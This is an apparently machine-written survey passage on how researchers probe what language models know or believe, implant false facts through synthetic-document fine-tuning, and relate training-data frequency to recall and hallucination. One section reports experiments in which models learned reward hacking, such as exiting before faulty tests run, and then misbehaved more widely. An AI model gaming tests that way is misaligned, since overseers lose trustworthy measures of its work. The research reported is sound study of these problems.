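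Lu tested four models on maths problems and questions about film actors, recording activations at the end of each answer, before asking the model to judge it. Lu derived probe directions for each subject using only the difference between right and wrong answers. Each direction was then tested on the other subject, in cases where the model had accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. In all eight tests, the accepted wrong answers tended to score higher than the rejected right answers, with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.87.

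Nobody can know something false, so a score that is high for confident mistakes doesn't measure knowledge. It looks more like a measure of belief, although Lu notes that it could also reflect error monitoring or commitment to an answer.

In *Inside-Out*, by contrast, the probe ranked answers better than the model's own "True" judgements did. The two results may be compatible, because Lu kept only confident judgements and tested each direction on a different subject, while Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same four types of question. A probe could rank answers better than the model's judgements on the types of question it was trained on and still repeat mistakes the model makes confidently.

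Probes can also predict whether a model will answer correctly before it has written anything. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports that probes separated questions the model could answer from ones it got wrong in all eight attempts, with AUCs of 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. The length of the question and the popularity of its subject explained little of the probes' accuracy.

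Such a probe might still detect only that a question is hard for models in general. To test this, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tried to predict one model's success from another model's activations. On the full test sets, this usually worked about as well as using the model's own activations, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for maths. A small part of the information a probe reads is therefore about what that particular model has stored.

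### Information that the model uses

A model may not know every fact that a probe can read from its internal states. In *Inside-Out*, the facts at least came from the model, since the probe was trained on other questions and could not have learned from them who makes the Volvo B58. But this doesn't establish that the model knew those facts, just as a doctor can learn from a blood sample that a patient has diabetes without the patient knowing it.

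On Ryle's account, knowledge is a capacity to get things right. A model therefore counts as knowing a fact that it can state after reasoning, or in a more helpful context, even if it usually answers wrongly. The case for knowledge is weaker when only a probe can extract the fact. Rose and Schaffer's dispositional belief doesn't clearly cover such a fact either, because the information has to be available for the believer to endorse, and here only the researcher can access it.

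Editing the activations, as in the "apple" and "apples" example, can test whether the model uses the information. Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT to explain why this test is needed. A probe that had learned the rules of the game could, in principle, compute the board from the list of moves in the activations, even if the model did not represent the board. So researchers edited the activations to change how the model represented a square, for example from black to white. The model's predicted moves changed as they would if it were using the represented board.

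There is some similar evidence for facts. The edits by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues usually shifted the balance between answers such as Paris and New York. But Gekhman and colleagues' main experiment reads activations without editing them. If moving Gemma's activations along the probe's direction made it answer "Volvo" more often, that would be evidence that the hidden fact can influence its answers.

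A successful edit shows that the activations can affect the output, but a strong edit might put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. The effect of an edit can also depend on its timing. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing activations along the same direction could change the model's answers in opposite ways at different points in one conversation.

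## Implanted facts: whether training changes what a model believes

Editing activations affects only one input, while training can change how a model treats a fact in every later conversation. Researchers have used training to implant false claims in models and then tested whether the models believe them.

Training a model on a false claim helps separate belief from knowledge, because nobody can know something false. When a model says that London is the capital of the United Kingdom, the answer may show knowledge, belief or both. If researchers train it to say, falsely, that professional bakers cook cakes at 450°F, the training can produce at most a belief. The researchers also know what the model said before, so they can attribute any change to the training.

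Researchers who train a model on an implanted fact can't assume that the model believes it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers this problem for researchers who want to test lie detectors on a model that lies about an implanted belief. To check that the implanting worked, they would need essentially the same methods they would use to find out what any model believes. An implanted fact therefore can't serve as a known belief for testing those methods.

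### Three ways to implant a claim

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. For each claim, the researchers had Claude write 20 system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that were as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best.

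Model editing changes selected weights directly. The researchers used AlphaEdit, which treats part of one layer as a lookup table. It finds the internal pattern for a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" and alters the weights so that this pattern leads to "450°F" instead of "350°F". It protects other facts by avoiding changes that would affect the activations for 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

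Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on invented texts that present the claim as true. The researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then proposed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and wrote and revised the documents. This produced 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens each. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document, mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the text, as in pretraining. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to mention the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

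Anthropic also uses the method as one step in training Claude to behave as intended, with documents that fit the principles it has written for the model.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, normally one at a time, in four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Number | Example | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data end | 5 | Syria's Assad regime crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Nothing about the event |
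| Events before the training data end | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 | The real outcome |
| Subtle falsehoods | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until they are three or four | Knowledge that conflicts with the claim on closer inspection |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic knowledge that plainly conflicts with the claim |

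The published list accurately describes some of the most recent events, including the shooting of Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025. A model that accepted those claims would have true beliefs, so the argument that it could not know them doesn't apply.

### From a cake recipe to a bakery's budget

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They measure whether the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning, whether it maintains the claim despite scrutiny and argument, and whether its activations represent the claim the way they represent ordinary facts. These measures resemble Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief but leave out accuracy, because the claims are deliberately false.

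The cake claim shows how the first measure works. Cakes are usually baked at about 350°F (177°C), but the implanted story gives the temperature as 450°F (232°C) and includes advice to use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla. A model that had only memorised a sentence could repeat the temperature if asked directly, so the researchers also tested it indirectly. They asked for code for a smart oven and a web page with a sample recipe, and they asked about heat safety in commercial bakeries without mentioning the claim. They also asked for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last, and therefore on how hot they run. A model fine-tuned on the cake documents used 450°F in its reasoning for this estimate.

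Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, classified each answer by whether it matched the false claim or the true one. The researchers calculated their rates only from answers that clearly matched one of the two. When asked about events after its training data ended, the original model often didn't commit to either claim.

Prompted models and models fine-tuned on documents both used most of the claims in these tasks, though they used egregious claims less. Models edited with AlphaEdit rarely used the claims, and often an edit changed one consequence of a claim but not the others. Part of the reason is that AlphaEdit links one short phrase to another, while the implanted stories had many connected parts. Its failure here doesn't show that direct editing could never produce a belief.

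### Scrutiny and debate

Prompted models behaved much less as if they believed the implanted facts once the researchers challenged them. In one test, the researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". Kansas voters actually rejected the abortion amendment, but in the implanted story it passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model now said that the amendment had failed, while the fine-tuned model still said that it had passed and gave the false vote share.

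The researchers also had Claude argue against each claim for four turns. In the published Kansas debates, the prompted model eventually conceded that its account was full of contradictions. The fine-tuned model defended the result by citing high turnout in rural counties, a detail from the implanted story. But Claude did not argue very well against it, mostly objecting that such a narrow win couldn't have had immediate legal effects, which is no reason to doubt who won. The comparison with ordinary knowledge is also complicated, because Sokol and colleagues talked sixteen models out of facts they had learned normally.

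A fine-tuned model might do all this by pretending. To test that, Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions, but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They then described situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. When the claim was a subtle falsehood or a false event dated before the end of the training data, the pretending model followed it much less often than the fine-tuned model did. This is good evidence that fine-tuning produced something other than pretence.

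Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before it answered. In one case it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. Models changed their position while reasoning at most about 10% of the time. The researchers suspect that current training gives models little reason to question what they have learned, so better-trained models might catch more of these errors.

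Outside evidence had a larger effect. When a search tool returned a detailed account of the truth, the fine-tuned models gave up their implanted claims much more often. They may still have believed those claims, since people also change their minds when they find good evidence. But a search result supporting the false claim swayed the original model about as much, even though it had learned the truth in pretraining. So the experiment may measure how models treat search results more than how firmly they hold beliefs.

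Egregious claims were the least stable. Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two masses is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The implanted law replaced the square with the cube, so doubling the distance would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The fine-tuned model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Yet when asked what was wrong with a text that stated the false law, the model could identify the law as the error.

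The request for a critique implied that the text contained a mistake, but this hint couldn't have supplied the right answer if the model no longer had it. In Ryle's terms, the model kept the capacity to recognise the true law and acquired a tendency to use the false one. The model resembles Karen, who gives the right answer in her physics exam but rejects it.

### What made a claim take hold

The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim was a good predictor of whether fine-tuning would implant it. Slocum and colleagues measured this probability before fine-tuning, using multiple-choice questions. It accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in success among the 24 claims on most of the measures. The same amount of text can therefore have quite different effects, depending on what the model has already learned.

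The variety of the documents mattered too, but only for some tests. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. Paraphrases of a single description were enough to teach a model to answer direct questions with the false claim, but the model needed much more varied documents to use the claim in estimates and reason about its consequences.

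The apparent reliability of the documents mattered surprisingly little. Replacing invented experts and institutions with real ones, or removing them, made no clear difference. The researchers also put a notice at the top of every document explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened the model's belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, although the model could easily tell, when asked, that such documents were untrustworthy. The result fits the way training works, since the loss does not depend on whether the text is true.

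One kind of warning that did work was an instruction, at the start of each training conversation, to pretend that the false claim was true. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the model no longer accepted the claim. They suggest that it had learned to play a part and that its ordinary answers hadn't changed.

### Implanted facts in the activations

Slocum and colleagues also trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about which category something belongs to, such as whether an airline is a company or a plant. They then tested the probe on statements of the implanted claim and of the real fact it replaced. They counted a success only when the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false.

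Both prompting and synthetic documents often succeeded on this test, except with the most egregious claims. Prompting's success casts doubt on the probe as a measure of belief, because prompted models quickly gave up the same claims under scrutiny. The probe may respond to whatever a model is going along with at the time, as Lampinen and colleagues' role-playing conversations also suggested.

The researchers therefore designed a harder test, which they call adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. The test needs the implanted true facts because without them the probe could succeed by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents,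 whether or not the model treated it as true.

This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. But when the researchers used synthetic documents to implant false events, it missed all the events dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before it. For the events it missed, it found no single direction in the activations that separated the false claim from real knowledge. When the researchers removed the implanted true facts, the probe detected more of the earlier events, so fine-tuning leaves a trace of where a claim came from.

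A model can represent two claims differently and still believe both, just as a person may remember reading one fact in a textbook and another in a sensational magazine without doubting either. Slocum and colleagues found signs of something like this when they examined the patterns their probe used. Some were expected, such as one that responds to false statements about geography, but others respond to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may have picked out claims that the documents presented as surprising.

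A linear probe's failure is also not enough to infer belief, since a more complex classifier might find a difference that the probe can't. Because the model had no earlier information about the most recent events, its acceptance of claims about them shows that training can add a belief, which is easier than replacing one.

### Whether a prompt can produce belief

Models prompted with a claim use it until someone challenges it, which looks more like following an instruction than believing the claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make prompting work better by training the model. Each training example put a claim in a marked section of the prompt, followed by a synthetic document written as if the claim were true. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict only the document. After many such examples, the model might learn to treat anything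 in the marked section as true.

Sutradhar and Roger tested it on claims that were not in the training data, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model that believed this should estimate a high altitude for Canada's capital, and should not say that it got the idea from its prompt. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it met both conditions. On simple questions, the rate of such answers was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. When the original model went along with a claim, it almost always mentioned the source.

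On estimates and questions about consequences, the new model did nearly as well as models fine-tuned on documents about only the claim being tested. But it gave up its claims more often than those models when a user objected twice and cited reliable sources. It also did badly on events after the end of its training data, although Slocum and colleagues had found such events the easiest to implant with documents. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no other information about these events, so it attributes them to the prompt.

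They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to train the model to use a claim without mentioning where it came from. This raised the rates further, but it also trained the model on the behaviour they were using to measure belief. As they acknowledge, the model could simply have learned not to mention the prompt.

For evidence that relied less on the model's wording, they used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle layers into words. They counted how often "false", "wrong" and similar words appeared in the lens's output while the model was processing an answer. When the prompt contained a false claim, these words appeared often for the original model, but for the retrained model they were about as rare as with a true claim. That is reasonable evidence that the prompt had affected more than the model's choice of words. It is weaker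 evidence of belief, because these words might also be rare when a model is playing a role.

If the retrained model believes that New York is the capital of Canada, the belief depends on both the weights and the prompt. Training made the model generally ready to accept claims in a certain position, but the prompt supplies the particular claim, which is gone once the prompt is removed. This would fit Beckmann and Butlin's virtual instance view, on which the believer is the model as it runs in one conversation.

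### An implanted view and later training

People's beliefs affect what they learn from experience, so later training offers another way to test an implanted belief. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, ran such a test using reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by cheating on the task. Earlier research had found that a model that learns to cheat can begin to misbehave in unrelated situations, and that a training prompt describing the cheating as acceptable can prevent this.

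If a statement in the prompt can protect a model, an implanted belief with the same content might too. Jose and Stastny fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as a good way for developers to find and fix flaws in their tests. The model did well on behavioural tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It expressed the favourable view in direct answers and related tasks, maintained it in debate, and rated examples of its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

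The researchers then trained both this model and the original on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which the models could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. After learning to cheat, the models with the implanted view scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, where higher is worse, while those without it scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The implanted view did not protect the model and seems to have increased its misbehaviour. A statement in the prompt did protect the original model.

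A second experiment shows that implanted material can influence later learning. The base model did not strongly associate reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that the outcomes of an action determine whether it is right. Jose and Stastny fine-tuned the model on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists, and then trained it to cheat. After both steps, the model gave consequentialist reasons much more often when answering ethical questions, but neither step had much effect alone.

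Jose and Stastny conclude that training on synthetic documents can create new associations but does not easily override those established in pretraining. The adversarial probe results suggest the same, since the claims the probe could not detect were mostly ones that contradicted little or no earlier knowledge. But both experiments used one model and one training environment, and 200 million tokens is a small amount compared with pretraining. The two sets of documents also differed in ways other than whether they had to override an old association.

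Jose and Stastny themselves raise another explanation. Documents that discuss cheating at length may strengthen the model's association between cheating and misalignment, even if they describe cheating favourably. The model could then have accepted what the documents said and still learned something harmful from them. If so, its later misbehaviour doesn't show that the favourable view was insincere or weakly held.

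### Depth and yes-or-no belief

Belief depth comes in degrees, but it is different from confidence. The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's tests could be unsure whether a patient had kidney disease and still act consistently on that uncertainty. The model with the false law of gravity may be fully confident in the law when it solves a physics problem and just as confident that the law is wrong when it reviews a text, so averaging its confidence in the law to 50% would describe neither answer.

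Depth of belief doesn't fall on a single scale either. A prompted claim about Kansas guides the model's work, and a standard probe can classify it as true, but the model drops it under scrutiny. The favourable view of reward hacking survived scrutiny but didn't shape later learning as intended. So there is no single threshold for belief unless someone first decides how much each test should count.

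In clear cases, we can still say whether a model believes an implanted fact. A model believes the false Kansas result, in any sense that depends on behaviour, if it asserts the result, uses it elsewhere and defends it when told to doubt itself. An edited model that rarely uses the new cake temperature does not believe it. For the gravity model, asking what one wants to predict is more useful than asking whether it believes the implanted fact. An engineer should expect it to get the physics problem wrong, but an editor might still use it to catch the mistake in a textbook. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case of belief, and measuring it more precisely may not produce a yes or a no.

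## Evidence from real training corpora: how often a fact appears and whether it is recalled

Slocum and colleagues knew which documents had taught their model that cakes should be baked at 450°F, because they had generated all 40,000 of them. Nobody has such a list for ordinary facts like the capital of the United Kingdom, which a model learns from an unknown number of web pages and books. Researchers who want to predict what a model will recall usually start by counting how often each fact occurs in the training text. Most of the knowledge in web-scale text appears infrequently, as Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia note in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), so it matters a great deal how models handle rare facts.

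### Counting a fact

A fact can be worded in many ways, so a search for one sentence would miss most of its occurrences. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) instead counted documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", those are documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find them, they used an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text this way took about three weeks.

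These counts are rough. The researchers read 300 of the matching documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the other 40% didn't help. Counting the documents that match just one of the names works even less well. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents naming either one didn't predict whether a model would answer correctly.

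Counting how often two names appear in the same document measures how strongly the text associates them, but not how they are related. Documents that mention both Barack Obama and Chicago would therefore count towards the false claim that he was born there.

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) counted mentions more carefully by labelling the people, places and things in English Wikipedia. It used the links that editors had added, an entity linker, and software that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. In an article about the quarterback Josh Allen, for example, "Buffalo" sometimes means the Buffalo Bills and sometimes the city. A language model judged that at least 97% of the passages retrieved with these labels referred to the right person, place or thing. For the longest lists of results, an exact search for the full name was right 84% of the time, and a search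 that also accepted nicknames and ignored capital letters was right only 27%.

Counting errors affect both the general trend and the apparent exceptions to it. If a search misses most mentions of a fact, the fact looks rare, and a model that recalls it will seem to have learned it from very few mentions.

### More documents, better recall

Kandpal and colleagues found a strong relationship between document counts and accuracy, even though their counts were rough. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around ten documents contained both names, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

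To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers measured how well people answered when given the relevant Wikipedia text. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, and so did language models when given the right passage. The questions about rare facts were therefore no harder to understand, although this doesn't show whether their answers were harder to remember.

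A retraining experiment gave better evidence that the documents themselves matter. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, then deleted every document matching a sample of questions, about 30% of the text, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents. Both models did badly on questions with few, so the deletions made little difference there. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but that can't easily explain why it lost most on the questions with many documents.

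In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) compared eight small models trained on the same Wikipedia text. They counted a fact each time a sentence contained both of its names, and tested each model by checking which of several possible answers it gave the highest probability. The models were correct on 79% to 89% of facts with at least 1,024 matching sentences, but on only 26% to 33% of the rest. Larger models did better on the rarer facts but had no clear advantage on the most frequent ones.

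To describe how accuracy rises with the count x, the researchers fitted the curve

F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α,

where a higher α means that a model learns more from each additional occurrence. Their best model, with 360 million weights, had an α of 0.120. The curve gives it a 12% chance of being right about a fact with no matching sentences, 19% with one, 34% with ten and 49% with a hundred. Each further gain takes many more occurrences than the last.

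The curve fits frequent facts poorly. It predicts 62% accuracy for a fact with 1,000 matching sentences and 71% for one with 10,000, but the model answered 85% of facts in the most frequent group correctly. The curve reaches 85% only at about three million matching sentences.

Extrapolating from one family of models is also risky. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 weights to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Nobody has built a model close to that size, yet Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall most of the Wikipedia facts in their test. The two sets of questions differ, so this doesn't refute the estimate, but models have clearly changed in more than size since BLOOM.

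### Rare facts learned and frequent facts forgotten

Gottesman and colleagues trained their own models on the labelled Wikipedia text, so they could see which facts appeared at each stage of training. They tested the largest model, with a billion weights, every 20,000 steps. They counted a fact as learned if the model got it wrong at one test and right at the next, and as forgotten if the reverse happened.

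The model learned 8% of facts that appeared in only one to ten passages, and forgot 5.2% of facts that appeared in more than 1,000. Some forgetting of frequent facts is unsurprising, because the model learns more of them and so has more to forget. A small change in probability can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Still, the results rule out a simple frequency threshold at which the model learns a fact and retains it.

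How a passage names things may explain part of the variation. Among facts that appeared more than ten times, those the model got right were somewhat more likely to have appeared with both names written out, rather than with "he" or "the 47th president" in place of a name. The difference was largest for the most frequent facts. The period of fastest learning also varied with the type of fact. The model learned countries fastest in the last fifth of its training and religions fastest in the fifth before that.

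Frequency also affects how easily a prompt can override a fact. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it continued with the false answer. The model repeated the false answer most readily when the subject and its true answer had rarely appeared together in training. Facts on which the model had switched between right and wrong answers during training were also easier to override. Frequency may therefore indicate how firmly a model holds a fact, although a model that continues with "Rome" may only be copying the previous sentence.

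### Facts that carry over between languages

A model can recall a fact in a language even if the fact rarely appeared in that language in its training text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tracked 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers publish its training text and saved copies from different stages. For each fact, they counted the documents in each language that contained both names in the fact.

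By the end of training, the correlation between the logarithm of the number of times a fact appeared and the probability that the model recalled it was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The model learned most of its facts early. It could recall about 80% of them in English after 50,000 steps, and the next 350,000 steps added little.

But the model also recalled many facts that were rare in the language of the question. In Arabic, for example, it recalled 209 facts that appeared less often than the threshold that best separated recalled facts from the others. Liu and colleagues think most such facts carried over from English, where they were much more common. The facts often concerned continents, religions or other subjects with few possible answers. Languages written in the Latin alphabet benefited from this transfer across a wider range of subjects, perhaps because names look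 alike. Bulgaria, for instance, is "Bulgària" in Catalan and "Bulgaristan" in Turkish.

A short list of possible answers also makes guessing easier, so some of these successes may not be transfer. The researchers have some evidence that guessing doesn't explain all of them. Among rare facts, they found that the model's activations for a question were more similar to those for its English version when the model recalled the fact than when it didn't. They did not test whether removing the English documents from the training text would remove the effect.

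The counts are also less reliable for languages that share an alphabet. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so a search for the pair finds documents in both languages.

### Facts that appear only once

Theory also links rare facts to errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text sets a minimum for how often a model will make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

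The proof uses the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical method for judging how much a sample has missed. Suppose a training text contains many statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are about people whose birthday it mentions only once. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the text. A model can only guess these birthdays, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If it gives dates as often as the source does, it will be wrong about 20% of the time.

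The number of people who appeared once matters only because it indicates how many other people the text left out. The model may have memorised the birthdays of everyone who appeared once, so its errors don't have to concern them.

The exact result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, w is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s = 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the second term is about 0.5% and the third about 1.5%. A perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) must then be wrong at least 18% of the time. This minimum gets closer to 20% as N grows. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 90%, so the minimum is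 negative and doesn't constrain the error rate.

Calibration usually means that a forecaster's probabilities match what happens, as when it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The theorem requires only a weak version of calibration. For the set of answers to which a model assigns more than a certain probability, δ is the difference between how often the model produces an answer in the set and how often one occurs in the source. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if a model produced these answers too often or too rarely, adjusting their probabilities would lower its loss.

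The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, each fact has a single wording, and the questions come from the same source as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, so no pattern in the text can help the model work out an answer it hasn't seen.

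The result applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. A developer can avoid these errors by training a model to say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, but the model will then no longer be calibrated to its training text.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on very simple models that choose each item in a list based only on the item before it. They trained the models on facts about films, such as their directors and years. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. It didn't reach 100% partly because the models also became worse calibrated, which lowers the minimum rate of false statements under the theory. Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned full language models on biographies and repeated as little as 5% of the examples. This made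 the models overconfident about what they had seen and reduced false statements by up to 40%, with no loss of accuracy. The theory allows this reduction because overconfidence worsens calibration.

### Facts that no document states

Models can be right about facts that their training text never states. Suppose the text says a woman was born in Lyon but never mentions her together with France. A model that has learned where Lyon is could still say that she was born in France. The count for this fact would be zero, and a theory that treated every unseen fact as a blind guess would wrongly predict an error.

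Kalai and Vempala exclude such cases from their theorem. They say there is no statistical reason for a model to make errors on facts that follow a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger. They also accept that patterns can help with facts that look arbitrary. A model normally can't work out what someone had for lunch on a given day, but it might guess correctly if that person eats the same lunch every day.

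Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that Kalai and Vempala's framework formally defines a fact as any statement that the source could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination. The framework also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be facts, so a model cannot infer which of them are facts from what it has seen. Das and Srivastava show that, under this assumption, a model that produces anything outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, even if it is badly calibrated.

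The objection therefore limits what the theorem can predict, but doesn't refute it. Birthdays come close to meeting the theorem's assumptions, but capital cities don't, because a model that always guessed the largest city would often be right. Predicting a model's errors from the share of facts that appear once would require knowing how many of the unseen facts the model can infer. This is hard to determine from real text, which is one reason researchers also train models on invented text.

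### From an answer back to the documents

Researchers can also start with a model's answer and look for the documents that produced it. The most direct method is to delete a document and retrain the model, as Kandpal and colleagues did with whole groups of documents, but retraining for every answer would take too much computation.

Influence functions estimate a document's effect on a model's answer without retraining the model. They calculate how giving the document slightly more weight in training would change the model's parameters, and how that change would affect the probability of the answer. If the probability would rise, the document counts as supporting the answer. The calculation relies on approximations that work best for small changes, so it is less reliable for predicting the effect of removing thousands of documents.

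*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied a related method to a model with 8 billion weights and more than 160 billion tokens of its training text. The method was better than keyword search at finding passages that affected the model's answers, but keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. Some influential passages didn't state the fact but reinforced general patterns, such as which names are common or what kind of answer suits a question. A count of matching documents therefore includes passages that had little effect and leaves out others that helped.

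Language models seem to draw on their training text differently when they recall facts and when they reason. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare factual questions with simple mathematical problems. Each factual question depended on a largely separate set of documents, and the answer often appeared in the most influential ones. The answers to the mathematical problems usually didn't appear in the most influential documents. The same documents tended to influence the models' answers to many problems of the same type, and they often showed how to carry out a method, for example with a formula or code.

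This suggests that counting predicts recall better than it predicts reasoning, because counting how often a particular answer appears would not show that a model had learned the method. But Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the training text, so they could have missed documents that contained the answers. Frequency also has some effect on reasoning. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did better at numerical problems whose terms were more common in the training text.

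Other tools look for matching text without estimating influence. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in the training text that share long runs of words with an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models. A match shows that the model had a chance to learn from the passage, but not that the answer depended on it. Gottesman and colleagues built an index that lets researchers look up the training steps at which the text mentioned a particular person or place, then compare copies of the model saved before and after those steps.

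### What a count says about a single fact

The correlation of 0.93 is between counts and the probability of recall, which is a rate across many facts with similar counts. Averaging hides the differences between those facts, so the correlation doesn't show how well counts predict whether a model will recall a particular fact.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict which individual facts the model would recall. For each language, they found the count that best separated recalled facts from unrecalled ones, and predicted recall for every fact at or above that count. The table shows the results for six languages. The last column is an estimate based on the total number of errors.

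| Language | Documents needed to predict recall | Correct predictions | Recalled despite a lower count | Not recalled despite a high enough count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 | about 210 |
| French | 19 | 64% | 134 | about 300 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 | about 310 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 63% | 384 | about 60 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 | about 10 or fewer |
| Greek | 483 | 84% | 190 | fewer than 10 |

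These figures are slightly too high, because the researchers chose each cut-off using the same facts they tested it on. The count adds very little in English. The model recalled roughly 80% of those facts, so predicting recall every time would have been almost as accurate as using the counts.

The type of error also depends on the language. In Greek and Russian, a high count was a good sign that the model would recall a fact, but a low count was weak evidence that it wouldn't. In English, nearly all the wrong predictions were about facts that the model failed to recall even though they appeared in at least 108 documents. Some of those failures may be due to the wording of the question, since Liu and colleagues used only one template for each type of fact.

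Counts of how often facts appear in the training data are more useful for predicting what share of those facts a model will recall than for predicting which ones. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many of a thousand drivers will have an accident without knowing which drivers will.

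## Controlled training experiments: the same data, different knowledge

OLMo-7B failed to recall some facts that were common in its English training text. How often those facts appeared can't explain why, because they also differed from the others in wording, context and the other information the text contained about the same people and places. Researchers can separate these influences by writing the training text themselves, or by training a model many times on the same text. They can then change one thing and see whether the model's knowledge changes.

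### Reciting a fact and answering a question

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people and wrote a short biography of each. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. Each biography had six sentences, always in the same order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on the biographies alone, until the models could complete them almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, such as which company Anya worked for, and asked the same questions about the other half.

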